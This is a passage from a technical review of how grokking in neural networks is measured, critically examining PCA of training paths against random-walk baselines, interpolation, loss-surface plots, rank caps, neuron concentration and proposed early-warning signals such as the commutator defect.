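$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

A path that turns sharply can still look almost one-dimensional, because the first principal component can hold most of the variance. Musat's model starts at (−1, 1), moves to about (0, 2) as it fits the data, and then drifts to about (1, 1), towards the general solution. The two legs are equal in length and meet at a right angle, but if checkpoints are evenly spaced along them, the first component holds 80% of the variance.

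The share also depends on the timing of the checkpoints. The first leg of the path in Musat's model takes about ten steps and the second takes hundreds, so checkpoints evenly spaced in time would nearly all lie on the second leg.

### The random-walk baseline

A random walk can look just as orderly, even though every step points in a new random direction. Each position includes all the earlier steps, so checkpoints far apart in time differ much more than neighbouring ones. This slow change dominates the variance, which is therefore not spread thinly over all the dimensions, even when there are thousands of them.

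Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the result for long walks in many dimensions. After centring, the share of component $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$. Since

$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6},$$

the first component holds $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%, and the second about 15%. The walk's position along component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to

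$$\frac1k\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\Big).$$

| Fraction of the walk completed | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two components form a smooth U when plotted against each other, with its lowest point halfway through the walk. Other pairs form more elaborate loops, known as Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions followed these curves closely. If the same U appeared in a plot of a grokking run, a reader could easily mistake its lowest point for the moment when the network switched from memorising to generalising.

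Real training paths resemble this baseline. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined three image classifiers, from a linear model to a large network trained on ImageNet, and found that both the shares of variance and the plotted curves looked like those of a random walk with drift, which is a steady push in one direction. They report that the first two components of a training run typically hold over 80% of the variance. These components hold 76% even in a walk without drift.

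Centring greatly affects this comparison. The table gives the first component's share for four simple paths. In the last row, drift moves the walk as far as its random steps do on average.

| Path | Centred | Only the starting point subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, at any speed | 100% | 100% |
| Two equal legs at a right angle | 80% | 92% |
| Random walk | 61% | 81% |
| Random walk with equal drift | 74% | 88% |

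Leaving out the centring raises the share for the same random walk by 20 percentage points, so shares from two studies that differ on this step cannot be compared directly.

One can also apply PCA to a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which gives a path through function space. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) does this for transformers that learn to fit a line to examples in their input. Networks with the same outputs appear at the same point even if their weights differ, so the paper can plot runs with different training data together, and the same method would work for different random seeds. The random-walk problem remains, and the paper treats the turning points in its plots as meaningful only because they agree with a separate measurement, the loss on inputs unlike those used in training.

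### How concentrated grokking runs are

Xu has applied PCA to grokking in a series of preprints. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97. Four, including addition and multiplication, grok with a weight decay of 1, and the other two never generalise. Xu recorded the attention matrices every 100 steps and centred the data. In the runs that grokked, the first principal component accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in each matrix's path, and Xu describes the movement as essentially one-dimensional.

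These shares are above the 61% expected from a plain random walk, but adding a moderate drift to the walk would account for them. In the limit of many steps and dimensions, the share ranges from 68% to 83% as the drift goes from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the length of the walk's random displacement. The share for the right-angled path is also within this range.

Xu reports that the shares lie 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline. Even 20 standard deviations could be less than ten percentage points, because each attention matrix has 16,384 weights, and the first share of a random walk in that many dimensions varies by less than half a percentage point from one simulation to the next. The preprint does not give the baseline's value. Exceeding the baseline means only that successive steps tend to point the same way, as one would expect of any training that makes progress, including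 progress at memorising.

Weight decay alone could produce part of the concentration. Starting weights that the loss does not maintain shrink in a straight line towards zero, and are down to about 6% of their original size when the addition networks grok, at about step 2,900. A random-walk baseline does not include this movement. Subtracting the shrunken starting weights from each checkpoint before applying PCA would show how much concentration is left.

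The comparison with controls is somewhat unclear. The text gives the range of 68% to 83% for the runs that grokked, while the abstract gives it for all 36 conditions, two thirds of which were controls. Runs without weight decay also had "moderately high" first shares. The runs also differ in length, because training stopped soon after a network generalised, while a control could continue for up to 200,000 steps.

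Grokking runs look more concentrated than memorising ones when PCA is applied to the positions of the weights, but the order reverses when it is applied only to recent updates. In Xu's analysis of the ten most recent updates, the leading directions were 2.8 times as strong as the next direction in the runs without weight decay and 1.4 times as strong in the runs that would grok. Xu's explanation is that pure memorisation produces updates that mostly point the same way, while a network forming a general circuit spreads its updates over more directions.

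### Changes in concentration before and after the onset

A single share for a complete run cannot show when anything happened. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) therefore recomputes the first share at each checkpoint from the path so far, again with centring, to trace how the concentration changes. If the path has been nearly straight, a fall in the share means it has started to turn.

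One of the two tasks uses Dyck strings, which are sequences of matched brackets. The network reads 24 brackets and gives the number still open at each position, after training on only 50 strings. In the run Xu describes in detail, the first share peaked at step 600 and then fell from about 87% to about 52%. Xu puts the onset at step 2,900, so the peak would have come 2,300 steps earlier.

That lead depends on the threshold. Step 2,900 is where test accuracy stayed at 98% or more for three measurements in a row. Another table in the same preprint uses a 95% threshold and lists the onset for the same seed as step 600, which is when the share peaked. With this definition, which Mehendale and Chopra also use, the turn does not come before the onset.

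In the other task, SCAN, a network translates commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into two jumps. Here the first share kept rising through the onset and beyond, so a fall in concentration is not a general sign that grokking is near. Xu suggests that the part of the network that reads the command may still have been settling into one direction while the part that writes the actions was already generalising.

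Xu's preprints are also inconsistent about modular arithmetic. Xu groups it with Dyck as a task where concentration falls before the onset, but in the preprint on the six operations, Xu says that concentration rises as grokking progresses.

For Dyck and SCAN, Xu reports that the first principal component explains only 15% to 30% of the variance in the control runs without weight decay, and 40% to 60% for the feedforward matrices in runs that grok. Both ranges lie below the 61% for a plain centred random walk, yet Xu also reports that all the matrices in the grokking runs exceed the random-walk baseline. This baseline takes steps of the same length as the real ones, in random directions, but without its values a reader cannot reconcile these figures.

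### Rebuilding a network from a few components

A more direct test of low dimensionality is to keep only a few components of the path and check whether the network still works. If $w_0$ is the starting point, $\Delta$ the total change in the weights and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the components, the rebuilt network is

$$w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v_i\cdot\Delta)\,v_i.$$

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, did this for transformers that learn addition, multiplication and $x^2+y^2$ modulo 97 at the same time. Each network uses the same inner layers for all three tasks but has a separate output layer for each. Across three network sizes and five strengths of weight decay, two to six components were enough to recover 95% of the final accuracy on every task. Recovering 99% sometimes took more than 30, mainly because of $x^2+y^2$. Xu kept the embeddings and output layers at their final values and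 rebuilt only the inner layers from the components.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the direction from a network's starting weights to its final weights is always enough on its own to rebuild the final network exactly. The test therefore measures how well the leading components line up with that direction. Each component also contains as many numbers as the part of the network it describes, so storing five of them takes more space than storing the final weights.

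The first component held 90% to 97% of the variance here. Xu subtracted the starting weights and does not mention centring. If the weights were not centred, a random walk would give 81%, and a random walk with equal drift 88%, so the excess over a random walk is much smaller than a comparison with the centred figure of 61% would suggest.

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, did not centre the data, because centring suppresses the main direction of drift, but reports similar reconstruction results either way. Reconstructions needed 5 to 10 components to reach 90% accuracy for networks trained on two tasks, and 3 to 8 for those trained on three. In the attention matrices, the first component's share of the variation was only 55% to 77% with two tasks and 49% to 65% with three. That share began at about 80% and declined over training. Control networks trained on three tasks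 without weight decay only memorised, and their paths were more one-dimensional, with a first-component share of 70% to 80%, compared with 50% to 55% in comparable networks that grokked.

### Directions of a path and directions of a matrix

The same two preprints describe the individual weight matrices as full-rank. This does not necessarily contradict Mehendale and Chopra, who counted something different and found that their transformer needed only 8 to 13 directions per matrix once it had generalised.

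A component of the path is one direction in the space of all weights. A direction of a matrix is one pattern that the matrix responds to. Suppose a matrix grows steadily from zero to the 4 × 4 identity. Its path is a straight line, so one component describes it completely, but the matrix has rank 4 at every moment after the start. The opposite can also happen. If $u$ is a unit vector in the plane at angle $\theta$, then

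$$uu^\top=\begin{pmatrix}\cos^2\theta & \cos\theta\sin\theta\\ \cos\theta\sin\theta & \sin^2\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

always has rank 1. As $\theta$ increases, however, the matrix travels round a circle in weight space, and two components share the variance equally. Neither count determines the other.

A second difference may explain most of the apparent conflict. Mehendale and Chopra removed directions from the weight matrix itself, whereas Xu removed them from the matrix's change since the start of training and then added the starting weights back. If training has replaced random starting weights with a compact solution, the change consists of that solution minus the starting weights. Random weights point in all directions, so the change has full rank even if the final matrix does not. Dropping half of the change's directions would leave part of the random starting weights in place.

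Xu's measurements fit this explanation, because the singular values of the weight changes are spread out much like those of a random matrix. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, about 51% of the directions account for 90% of the squared norm, and about 77% account for 99%. In the weight changes Xu measured, the corresponding averages were 44% to 52% and 77% to 80%.

Keeping 64 of 128 directions in every inner matrix of the smallest network gave 67% accuracy at a weight decay of 0.1 and 3.5% at a weight decay of 1. Xu infers that stronger weight decay makes the solution depend on more directions. Another possible explanation is that stronger decay leaves smaller final weights, which the same amount of leftover noise disrupts more easily. Removing directions from the final matrices, as Mehendale and Chopra did, would distinguish between these explanations.

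### Straight lines between checkpoints

PCA locates checkpoints but does not describe the loss between them. Straight-line interpolation takes two checkpoints $w_A$ and $w_B$ and computes the loss at a series of points

$$w(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,w_A+\alpha\,w_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, measured the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final weights of several networks. The loss usually fell smoothly, with no significant barrier. This suggested that an easy route was available, although training had not followed it.

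The loss can also rise along the straight line between two checkpoints even if it never rose along the path that training took. Take a single neuron with an incoming weight $u$ and an outgoing weight $v$, and suppose that it fits the data exactly when $uv = 1$. A network can move from $u = 4$, $v = 0.25$ to $u = v = 1$ and keep the product at 1 throughout. The midpoint of the straight line between them has $u = 2.5$ and $v = 0.625$, whose product is 1.56, so the loss is higher there. A rise in loss on the line between a memorising and a general checkpoint therefore does not mean that the loss had to rise during training.

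Xu in effect ran an interpolation test on networks that had grokked, moving along the line from the starting weights to the final ones. Stopping 5% short of the final weights, or going 5% beyond them, reduced accuracy to chance. A plot of accuracy along this line would show almost the whole rise in the last 5%. This does not indicate when accuracy rose during training, because the real run never passed through the points on the line just short of the end.

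The same test shows that components with little variance can strongly affect accuracy. A missing part with 5% of the total length accounts for only 0.25% of the squared length, which is what PCA measures. The rebuilt networks with two tasks reached 90% accuracy only when their components captured more than 99% of the variance. At high weight decay, adding one more component could raise accuracy from chance to 99%. A two-dimensional plot that captures 95% of the variance in a path can therefore omit weight changes that the network needs to perform its tasks.

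When Xu left out any one of the first three components, all three tasks failed, and Xu concludes that these components belong to machinery the tasks share. But if networks of this kind fail when they are 5% short of their final weights, leaving out a large component would probably break every task whatever it contained.

In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2022) varied the data, starting weights, optimiser and architecture of image classifiers to test how far the shape of an interpolation curve can be trusted. The shape did not reliably indicate the final network's test accuracy, and a barrier did not mean that training had gone badly. They studied ordinary training, so such curves may still be useful for studying grokking, but anyone who interprets a barrier as a sign of a transition needs other evidence.

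### Loss surfaces

A loss surface extends the line to a plane. Starting from a network $w^*$, one picks two directions $\delta$ and $\eta$ and plots

$$f(a,b)=L(w^*+a\,\delta+b\,\eta)$$

as a landscape or a contour map, where $L$ is the loss. Researchers often draw the training path on top.

Li and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, described two ways in which plots of the loss surface mislead. The first is that a step of fixed size changes a network with small weights more than one with large weights, so the surface looks steeper around small weights even if the two networks compute the same function. They corrected for this by scaling each part of a random direction to match the size of the corresponding weights. This correction is especially important for grokking, where the weight norm often changes a great deal during a run.

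The other problem is that a training path hardly moves along two random directions, because in a space of many dimensions they are almost at right angles to it. Li and colleagues therefore plotted paths along their first two principal components, which captured 40% to 90% of the variation. This brings back the random-walk problem, because the first two components of a random walk capture 76% of its variation and also trace a smooth curve.

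Even with well-chosen directions, the surface shows the loss at each checkpoint's projection onto the plane, which can differ from the checkpoint's own loss. Suppose the horizontal axis runs through (0, 0) and (4, 0), as in the earlier example. A checkpoint at (2, 3) would appear at (2, 0), and the plot would give the loss at (2, 0), a point the path never passed through. During the plateau, the training loss is close to zero at every checkpoint, but if the path is curved, the surface could show it crossing a high ridge. Labelling each checkpoint with its own loss and its distance from the plane would keep readers from mistaking the ridge for a rise in training loss.

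### Two swapped neurons

Comparing separate runs adds a further difficulty, which a network with two neurons is enough to demonstrate. The network takes one number $x$ and computes

$$f(x)=v_1\max(u_1x,0)+v_2\max(u_2x,0).$$

Network A uses its first neuron for positive inputs and its second for negative ones. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order.

| Network | $u_1$ | $v_1$ | $u_2$ | $v_2$ | Output for $x=2$ | Output for $x=-2$ |
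|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B compute the same function, the absolute value of $x$, and differ only in the order of their neurons. Yet they are $\sqrt{8}\approx2.83$ units apart, further than either is from the origin. Their midpoint outputs 0 for every input, so an interpolation plot would show a high barrier between them.

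A researcher could take the general endpoint from another seed to avoid choosing it from the run under study, but the position $s$ would then mostly reflect how the two networks happen to order their neurons. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible helps only if the two networks have learned similar neurons. On modular addition, different seeds often use different frequencies, so there may be no good match.

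### Measuring distance by change in outputs

The Fisher metric is unaffected by the reordering and rescaling of neurons, because it measures how far a network's output probabilities move. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to answer $y$ for input $x$, a small change in the weights has a length $d\ell$ given by

$$d\ell^2=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\big(d\log p(y\mid x)\big)^2,$$

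where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the inputs. Adding up these lengths along a run gives the total distance travelled. A change in the weights that leaves every probability as it was has length zero, so A and B, or two networks that differ only by a rescaling of neurons, count as the same point.

Gains in confidence also count for less under this metric when the network is already confident. With two possible answers, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.5 to 0.9 covers a distance of 0.93, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 covers only 0.44. The difference between the two logits grows by a similar amount in each case, 2.2 and 2.4. A network whose weights keep growing after its answers have settled can therefore move far in weight space but hardly at all by this measure.

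Manning-Coe and colleagues measured the path in this way when they compared grokking with steady learning, and found that networks that grok follow a nearly straight path. A path counts as straight if it is about as short as the shortest route between its endpoints through the space of possible output probabilities. Unlike PCA, this measure is unaffected by the order of the neurons or by weight drift that leaves the outputs unchanged.

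A nearly straight path also limits how far a network can have detoured through confident wrong answers on the inputs included in the average. Suppose that on one pair modulo 113, a network goes from even guessing to near certainty in a wrong answer, and then to near certainty in the correct one. It would travel a distance of about 6.1, although the direct route is about 3.0. The choice of inputs is therefore crucial. On the training pairs alone, a network would hardly move after memorising them, and we could learn almost nothing about the transition from the path.

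The straightness of the path does not depend on how fast the weights move along it. They could stay still for most of the plateau and then cover the whole distance at the onset, or they could advance a little at every step, and the path would be equally straight. Distinguishing a gradual transition from a sudden one would require plotting the distance travelled, measured over all pairs, against the training step.

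## Interventions and forecasts

Plotting a measure against the training step shows when it changes, but not whether the change makes the network generalise. Suppose a general circuit grows steadily during training. One measure changes when the circuit reaches a fifth of its final strength, and test accuracy jumps when it reaches half. The measure then changes before test accuracy does in every run, whatever the seed or speed of training. But forcing the measure to its final value would not improve test accuracy, because test accuracy depends on the circuit rather than on the measure.

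In one addition run, the largest singular value of the attention matrices separated from the others at about step 2,800, shortly before the network generalised at about step 3,100. Xu took this separation to be part of the mechanism. On Dyck strings and SCAN commands, however, it came after generalisation, and Xu then attributed it to weight decay acting on a network that had already generalised.

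Mehendale and Chopra used Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series help predict another. In their small network, changes in test accuracy helped predict changes in effective rank in all 15 runs, while the reverse held in at most six. They treat this result as evidence only of the order of the changes, and base their conclusion about cause on experiments that change the rank directly.

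### Capping the rank

To cap the rank of a matrix $W$, Mehendale and Chopra write it as a product of two thinner matrices,

$$W = AB,$$

and train $A$ and $B$ instead. If $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, the rank of $W$ can never exceed $r$. In their transformer, the matrix into the neurons has 128 × 512 = 65,536 entries, and with $r = 16$ the two factors have only 10,240. The finished solution needs about 13 directions of this matrix and 8 of the embedding, so a cap of 16 still leaves room for it. If low rank drove grokking, networks that had it from the start should grok sooner.

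However, training the factors differs from training the matrix, even without a cap. Take a single weight $w = ab$ and let $g$ be the gradient with respect to $w$. A small step of plain gradient descent on $a$ and $b$ changes $w$ by about

$$-\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,g,$$

compared with $-\eta g$ for an ordinary weight. If $a = b = 2$, the change is eight times as large as usual, and if $a = b = 0.1$, it is fifty times smaller. The penalty on large weights changes too. Penalising $a^2+b^2$ costs at least $2|w|$, where an ordinary penalty costs $w^2$. For whole matrices, the equivalent of $|w|$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and penalising it favours low rank.

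Mehendale and Chopra therefore compare each capped network with a factorised control, which has the same product form but an inner dimension of 128, large enough to allow full rank. They ran five seeds for each setting. The mean onset in the table includes only the runs that grokked.

| Matrix written as a product | Inner dimension $r$ | Runs that grokked | Mean onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
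| Into the neurons | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Into the neurons | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Into the neurons | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Into the neurons | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Into the neurons | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

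Capping the rank of the matrix into the neurons at 32, 24 or 16 never made the mean onset of grokking earlier, and capping the rank of the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that low rank drives grokking.

The comparison would still miss a moderate effect, because onsets within one setting vary by thousands of steps and the difference between the control and the cap at 32 has a standard error of about 3,100 steps. When the embedding was capped, runs succeeded more often at 24 than at the looser cap of 32, which a shortage of directions can't explain. With a cap of 16 on the matrix into the neurons, final test accuracy averaged 94.5% including the two failed runs, so those runs had probably generalised to a large extent without reaching the 95% threshold.

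The control, which writes the first matrix as a product but sets no cap, matters most in the small network. There it moved the onset of grokking from step 12,483 to step 1,667. Adding a cap of 32 delayed the onset to step 4,133, about two and a half times as late. Without the control, Mehendale and Chopra would have compared the capped network with the ordinary one and concluded that the cap made grokking three times as fast. In the transformer, the factorisation itself slows grokking, so without the control a harmless cap of 32 would look harmful.

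They also lowered the rank without factorisation, by penalising the nuclear norm of the small network's first matrix. By step 11,500, its effective rank was 78.5 instead of about 116, and the onset came later, at step 16,200 instead of 12,700. A penalty three times as strong prevented learning. Using a penalty avoids the problem with factorisation, but the small network's solution uses most of its directions, so removing some of them would probably be harmful anyway.

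In the small network, a fall in effective rank can't be necessary to start the transition, because the rank does not fall before the onset. The fall in rank that accompanies the transition could still help to complete it. Testing this in the transformer would require keeping the rank high through the transition and checking whether test accuracy still rises.

### Spreading the solution over more neurons

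Networks often seem to concentrate their solution in fewer neurons as they grok. Sager and colleagues measured this on addition modulo 31 with the participation ratio. If $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights and the layer has $n$ neurons, then

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{n\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

Multiplying this by $n$ gives an effective number of neurons. Four neurons with outgoing sizes 2, 2, 0 and 0 have an effective number of two.

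Under standard training, the ratio was 0.997 when the network first fitted its training data. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, it had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, and it hardly changed afterwards. Judged only on timing, the ratio would be a good progress measure, because it falls during the plateau and levels off at the onset of generalisation.

Sager and colleagues then prevented the concentration. They call the gradient of a neuron's incoming weights its credit, and credit equalisation makes the lengths of these gradients more alike without turning them:

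$$\tilde g_j=\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}\Big((1-\beta)\|g_j\|+\beta\,\bar g\Big).$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient length over the layer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly each neuron's gradient length is pulled towards that average. If a layer has two neurons with gradients of length 1 and 3, then $\beta = 0.5$ changes the lengths to 1.5 and 2.5, and $\beta = 1$ changes both to 2. The optimiser Adam then uses the altered gradients as usual.

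Full equalisation raised the effective number of neurons from about 154 to 254 out of 256, and the network still learned to add with waves. With or without equalisation, a fitted sum of waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. Training loss stayed within a few percent of its usual value, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, equalisation raised the effective number from 332 to 2,046.

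Outgoing weights could exaggerate the change, because rescaling a neuron changes these weights without changing the neuron's effect. Sager and colleagues checked this by removing each neuron in turn and measuring the change in the correct logit. Participation computed from these logit changes rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so equalisation spreads the computation, though less completely than the weights suggest.

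In these runs, concentration depends on how the optimiser treats neurons with small gradients, so it is not inherent to the general solution. Weight decay enters the update along with the gradient, and a neuron whose gradient is small compared with the decay loses its outgoing weights. Equalising the gradients after a network had grokked spread its concentrated solution over more neurons, while test accuracy stayed above 95%. Using concentration to track progress would therefore show almost no progress in an equalised network, even though the network generalises.

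### The commutator defect

Xu proposes a warning signal based on the order of training steps. Take two random batches of training examples, A and B. A step on A followed by a step on B usually ends at a slightly different point from the same steps in reverse order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the first steps:

$$D=\frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|}.$$

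Here $\theta_{AB}$ is the set of weights after A then B, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at the starting point. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. For small steps,

$$D\approx\frac{\|H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B\|}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|},$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of curvature, which record how the gradients change as the weights move. Xu uses the defect as a measure of curvature for this reason.

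Suppose a network has one weight $w$, currently 0, and the step size is 0.1. Batch A has the gradient $w-1$ and batch B has $2(w+1)$. Training on A and then B ends at −0.12, and the reverse order ends at −0.08. The defect is the distance between these end points divided by the product of the two first-step lengths, which is 0.04/(0.1 × 0.2) = 2. If the gradients are instead $w-0.1$ and $2(w+0.1)$, the curvature is the same, but the gradients at $w = 0$ are ten times smaller and the defect is 20.

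The defect can rise because the gradients are shrinking, as they do when a network fits its data. With cross-entropy, curvature tends to shrink too, which can cancel the effect. Plotting the distance and the gradient lengths separately would show which is changing.

Xu sets an alarm at the first step where the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. In all 12 modular arithmetic runs at the main learning rate, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, 11 of them after an alarm. On Dyck strings, 15 of 16 runs grokked. Xu reports in the text that 14 of these had an alarm beforehand, but lists all 15 in the table.

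As with the peak in concentration, the size of the lead depends heavily on the threshold. For six runs, the table applies both of Xu's thresholds: reaching 95% test accuracy once, and reaching at least 98% for three measurements in a row.

| Task and seed | Alarm | First at 95% | Lead | Steady at 98% | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
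| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 7,500 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 6,500 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 7,200 | 6,200 |

The alarm still comes before the onset when the onset is set at 95%, but the leads are much shorter than at 98%. In the Dyck runs, the alarm comes at step 200 for all three seeds, so it cannot indicate which will grok first. Xu measured the defect at most once every 100 steps, so step 200 was no later than the third measurement, one of the three used to set the baseline. At a learning rate ten times lower, the Dyck seed with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) grokked last, at step 44,000, and the seed with the latest alarm (step 13,500) grokked first, at step 29,000.

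### A law that a clock would also follow

Xu reports that the lead grows with the time to grok according to a power law,

$$t_{\text{grok}}-t_{\text{alarm}} = C\,t_{\text{grok}}^{\alpha},$$

and suggests using it to predict when generalisation will follow an alarm. The fit on SCAN looks excellent, with $\alpha = 1.18$ and an $R^2$ of 0.990, which means that it explains 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. But $t_{\text{grok}}$ appears on both sides. If the alarm comes early, the lead is nearly equal to $t_{\text{grok}}$ and has to rise with it.

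An alarm fixed at step 1,000 in every run gives $\alpha = 1.21$ and an $R^2$ of 0.985 on the same 11 SCAN grokking times. The power law therefore provides almost no evidence that the defect contains information about when grokking will begin. A better test would be to predict $t_{\text{grok}}$ from the defect-based alarm in new runs and compare the errors with those of predictions based on the learning rate alone.

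Negative controls also raise doubts about the alarm. In the earlier preprint, Xu found that the defect rose to 30 to 50 times its early value on the two arithmetic operations that never generalised, well past the factor of ten in the alarm rule. It eventually rose more than 500-fold in the networks that grokked, but Xu acknowledges that the two groups overlap early in training and can be separated only in retrospect. For Dyck and SCAN, Xu reports no false positives in six runs without weight decay, on the grounds that none of them grokked. But a false positive is an alarm in a run that never groks, so the number of false positives is the number of those six runs that set off the alarm.

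### Raising and suppressing the defect

Xu also changed the training to raise or suppress the defect. To raise it, Xu either pushed the weights along the difference $\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}$ or added random noise. To suppress it, Xu confined each gradient to the main directions of an earlier run's path, found with principal component analysis. The table gives the approximate step at which the networks grokked.

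| Change to training | Modular addition | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| Push along the commutator | 3,200 | Did not grok | 1,500 |
| Random push or noise | 3,200 | 8,500 | 40% sooner |
| Gradient confined to the main directions | Did not grok | 28,500 | 4,500 |

On modular addition, 27 runs with pushes of different sizes grokked at the usual time. A high defect is not enough to make grokking happen earlier on this task, and Xu describes the defect as a sign of the transition, not a way to control it.

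The speed-up on SCAN is doubtful. Xu reports that the run with noise grokked 32% faster than the fastest unaltered seed, but its 8,500 steps are only about 11% fewer than that seed's 9,500. The three ordinary runs at the same learning rate in the table of leads grokked even sooner, at between 6,500 and 7,200 steps. The halved time on Dyck is more striking, but the Dyck experiments do not include a push of the same size in a random direction, so the gain could come from disturbing the weights in any direction.

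Xu concludes from the last row that the curvature dynamics are necessary for grokking. But this intervention changes far more than the defect. On modular arithmetic, it let the network train in only 16 of about 290,000 directions, and confining the gradient to 16 random directions also stopped grokking. Xu accepts that any subspace this small is too restrictive.

Partial suppression seems more informative. Removing three quarters of the gradient outside the main directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while the same treatment with random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps. But 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so this control shrank nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. Adam largely cancels such a change because it scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the control hardly altered training. The experiment still supports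 the conclusion that these networks need to move in more directions than the few that dominate the plot of their path.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

An older proposal uses only the training loss. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that in networks that later generalised, the loss often oscillated early in training. They measured the oscillation over the first 400 steps by removing the slow trend from the loss curve and taking the variance of what remained.

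Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97, varying the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Heatmaps of early variance and of test accuracy after 10,000 steps look similar across these settings, and they conclude that early oscillations can indicate whether a network will grok. In one example, the network had memorised its training data within 300 steps and generalised at about step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would save most of the computation in a failed run.

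But the learning rate and weight decay affect both how much the loss oscillates and whether the network generalises, so the two heatmaps could match even if the oscillations don't predict whether an individual run will generalise. One could check by fixing both settings and testing whether the variance separates the seeds that grok from those that don't. Notsawo and colleagues also report that high learning rates increase the oscillations without directly leading to grokking. And they count every network that generalises as grokking, whether or not there was a delay, so their signal may only distinguish settings that lead to generalisation from settings that don't.

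Neither this signal nor the defect has yet been used to forecast grokking. That would require a fixed rule, a prediction for each new run before its outcome is known, and a count of misses and false alarms. Xu comes closer, since the alarm rule from modular arithmetic carried over unchanged to SCAN and Dyck strings, but the lead times were measured afterwards, on finished runs. Notsawo and colleagues compare two maps by eye and give no threshold for turning a variance into a prediction. They also fit a curve for when generalisation happens, $t = a\,r^{-\gamma} + b$, where $r$ is the fraction of pairs used for training, and use it to decide when to abandon a run. This curve uses the amount of data but no measurements from inside the network.

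### A plateau without visible development

On modular addition, signs of the general solution build up long before the onset. Manning-Coe and colleagues found no such build-up on a task based on the Ising model of magnetism. Each input is a 16 × 16 grid of cells, called spins, each with a value of +1 or −1. The network classifies each grid as coming from the ordered phase, where neighbouring spins tend to agree, or the disordered phase. It has two layers that scan the grid for local patterns and one fully connected layer, and it trains on 300 grids.

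The finished network relies on a quantity that physicists call the energy,

$$E=-\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle}\sigma_i\sigma_j,$$

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring spins and the grid wraps around at its edges. A grid with all its spins equal has 512 matching pairs and an energy of −512. If the left half is +1 and the right half −1, the spins add up to zero, as they roughly do in a disordered grid. But only 32 pairs disagree, so the energy is −448, close to the minimum. Counting the spins would misclassify this grid, whereas the energy shows that it is highly ordered.

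Manning-Coe and colleagues tracked how strongly each neuron's input correlated with the energy, giving more weight to more active neurons. In networks that grokked, this measure stayed roughly constant in every layer throughout the plateau. It rose only at the transition and kept rising after accuracy had levelled off.

During the plateau on the Ising task, the weights moved almost straight towards the origin, as measured with the Fisher metric. They would move this way if weight decay were shrinking all of them together. On modular addition, the path pointed much less towards the origin. The Ising result suggests that the plateau is mostly the time the weights take to shrink. They start too large, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, and the network begins to learn the useful feature only once they are smaller.

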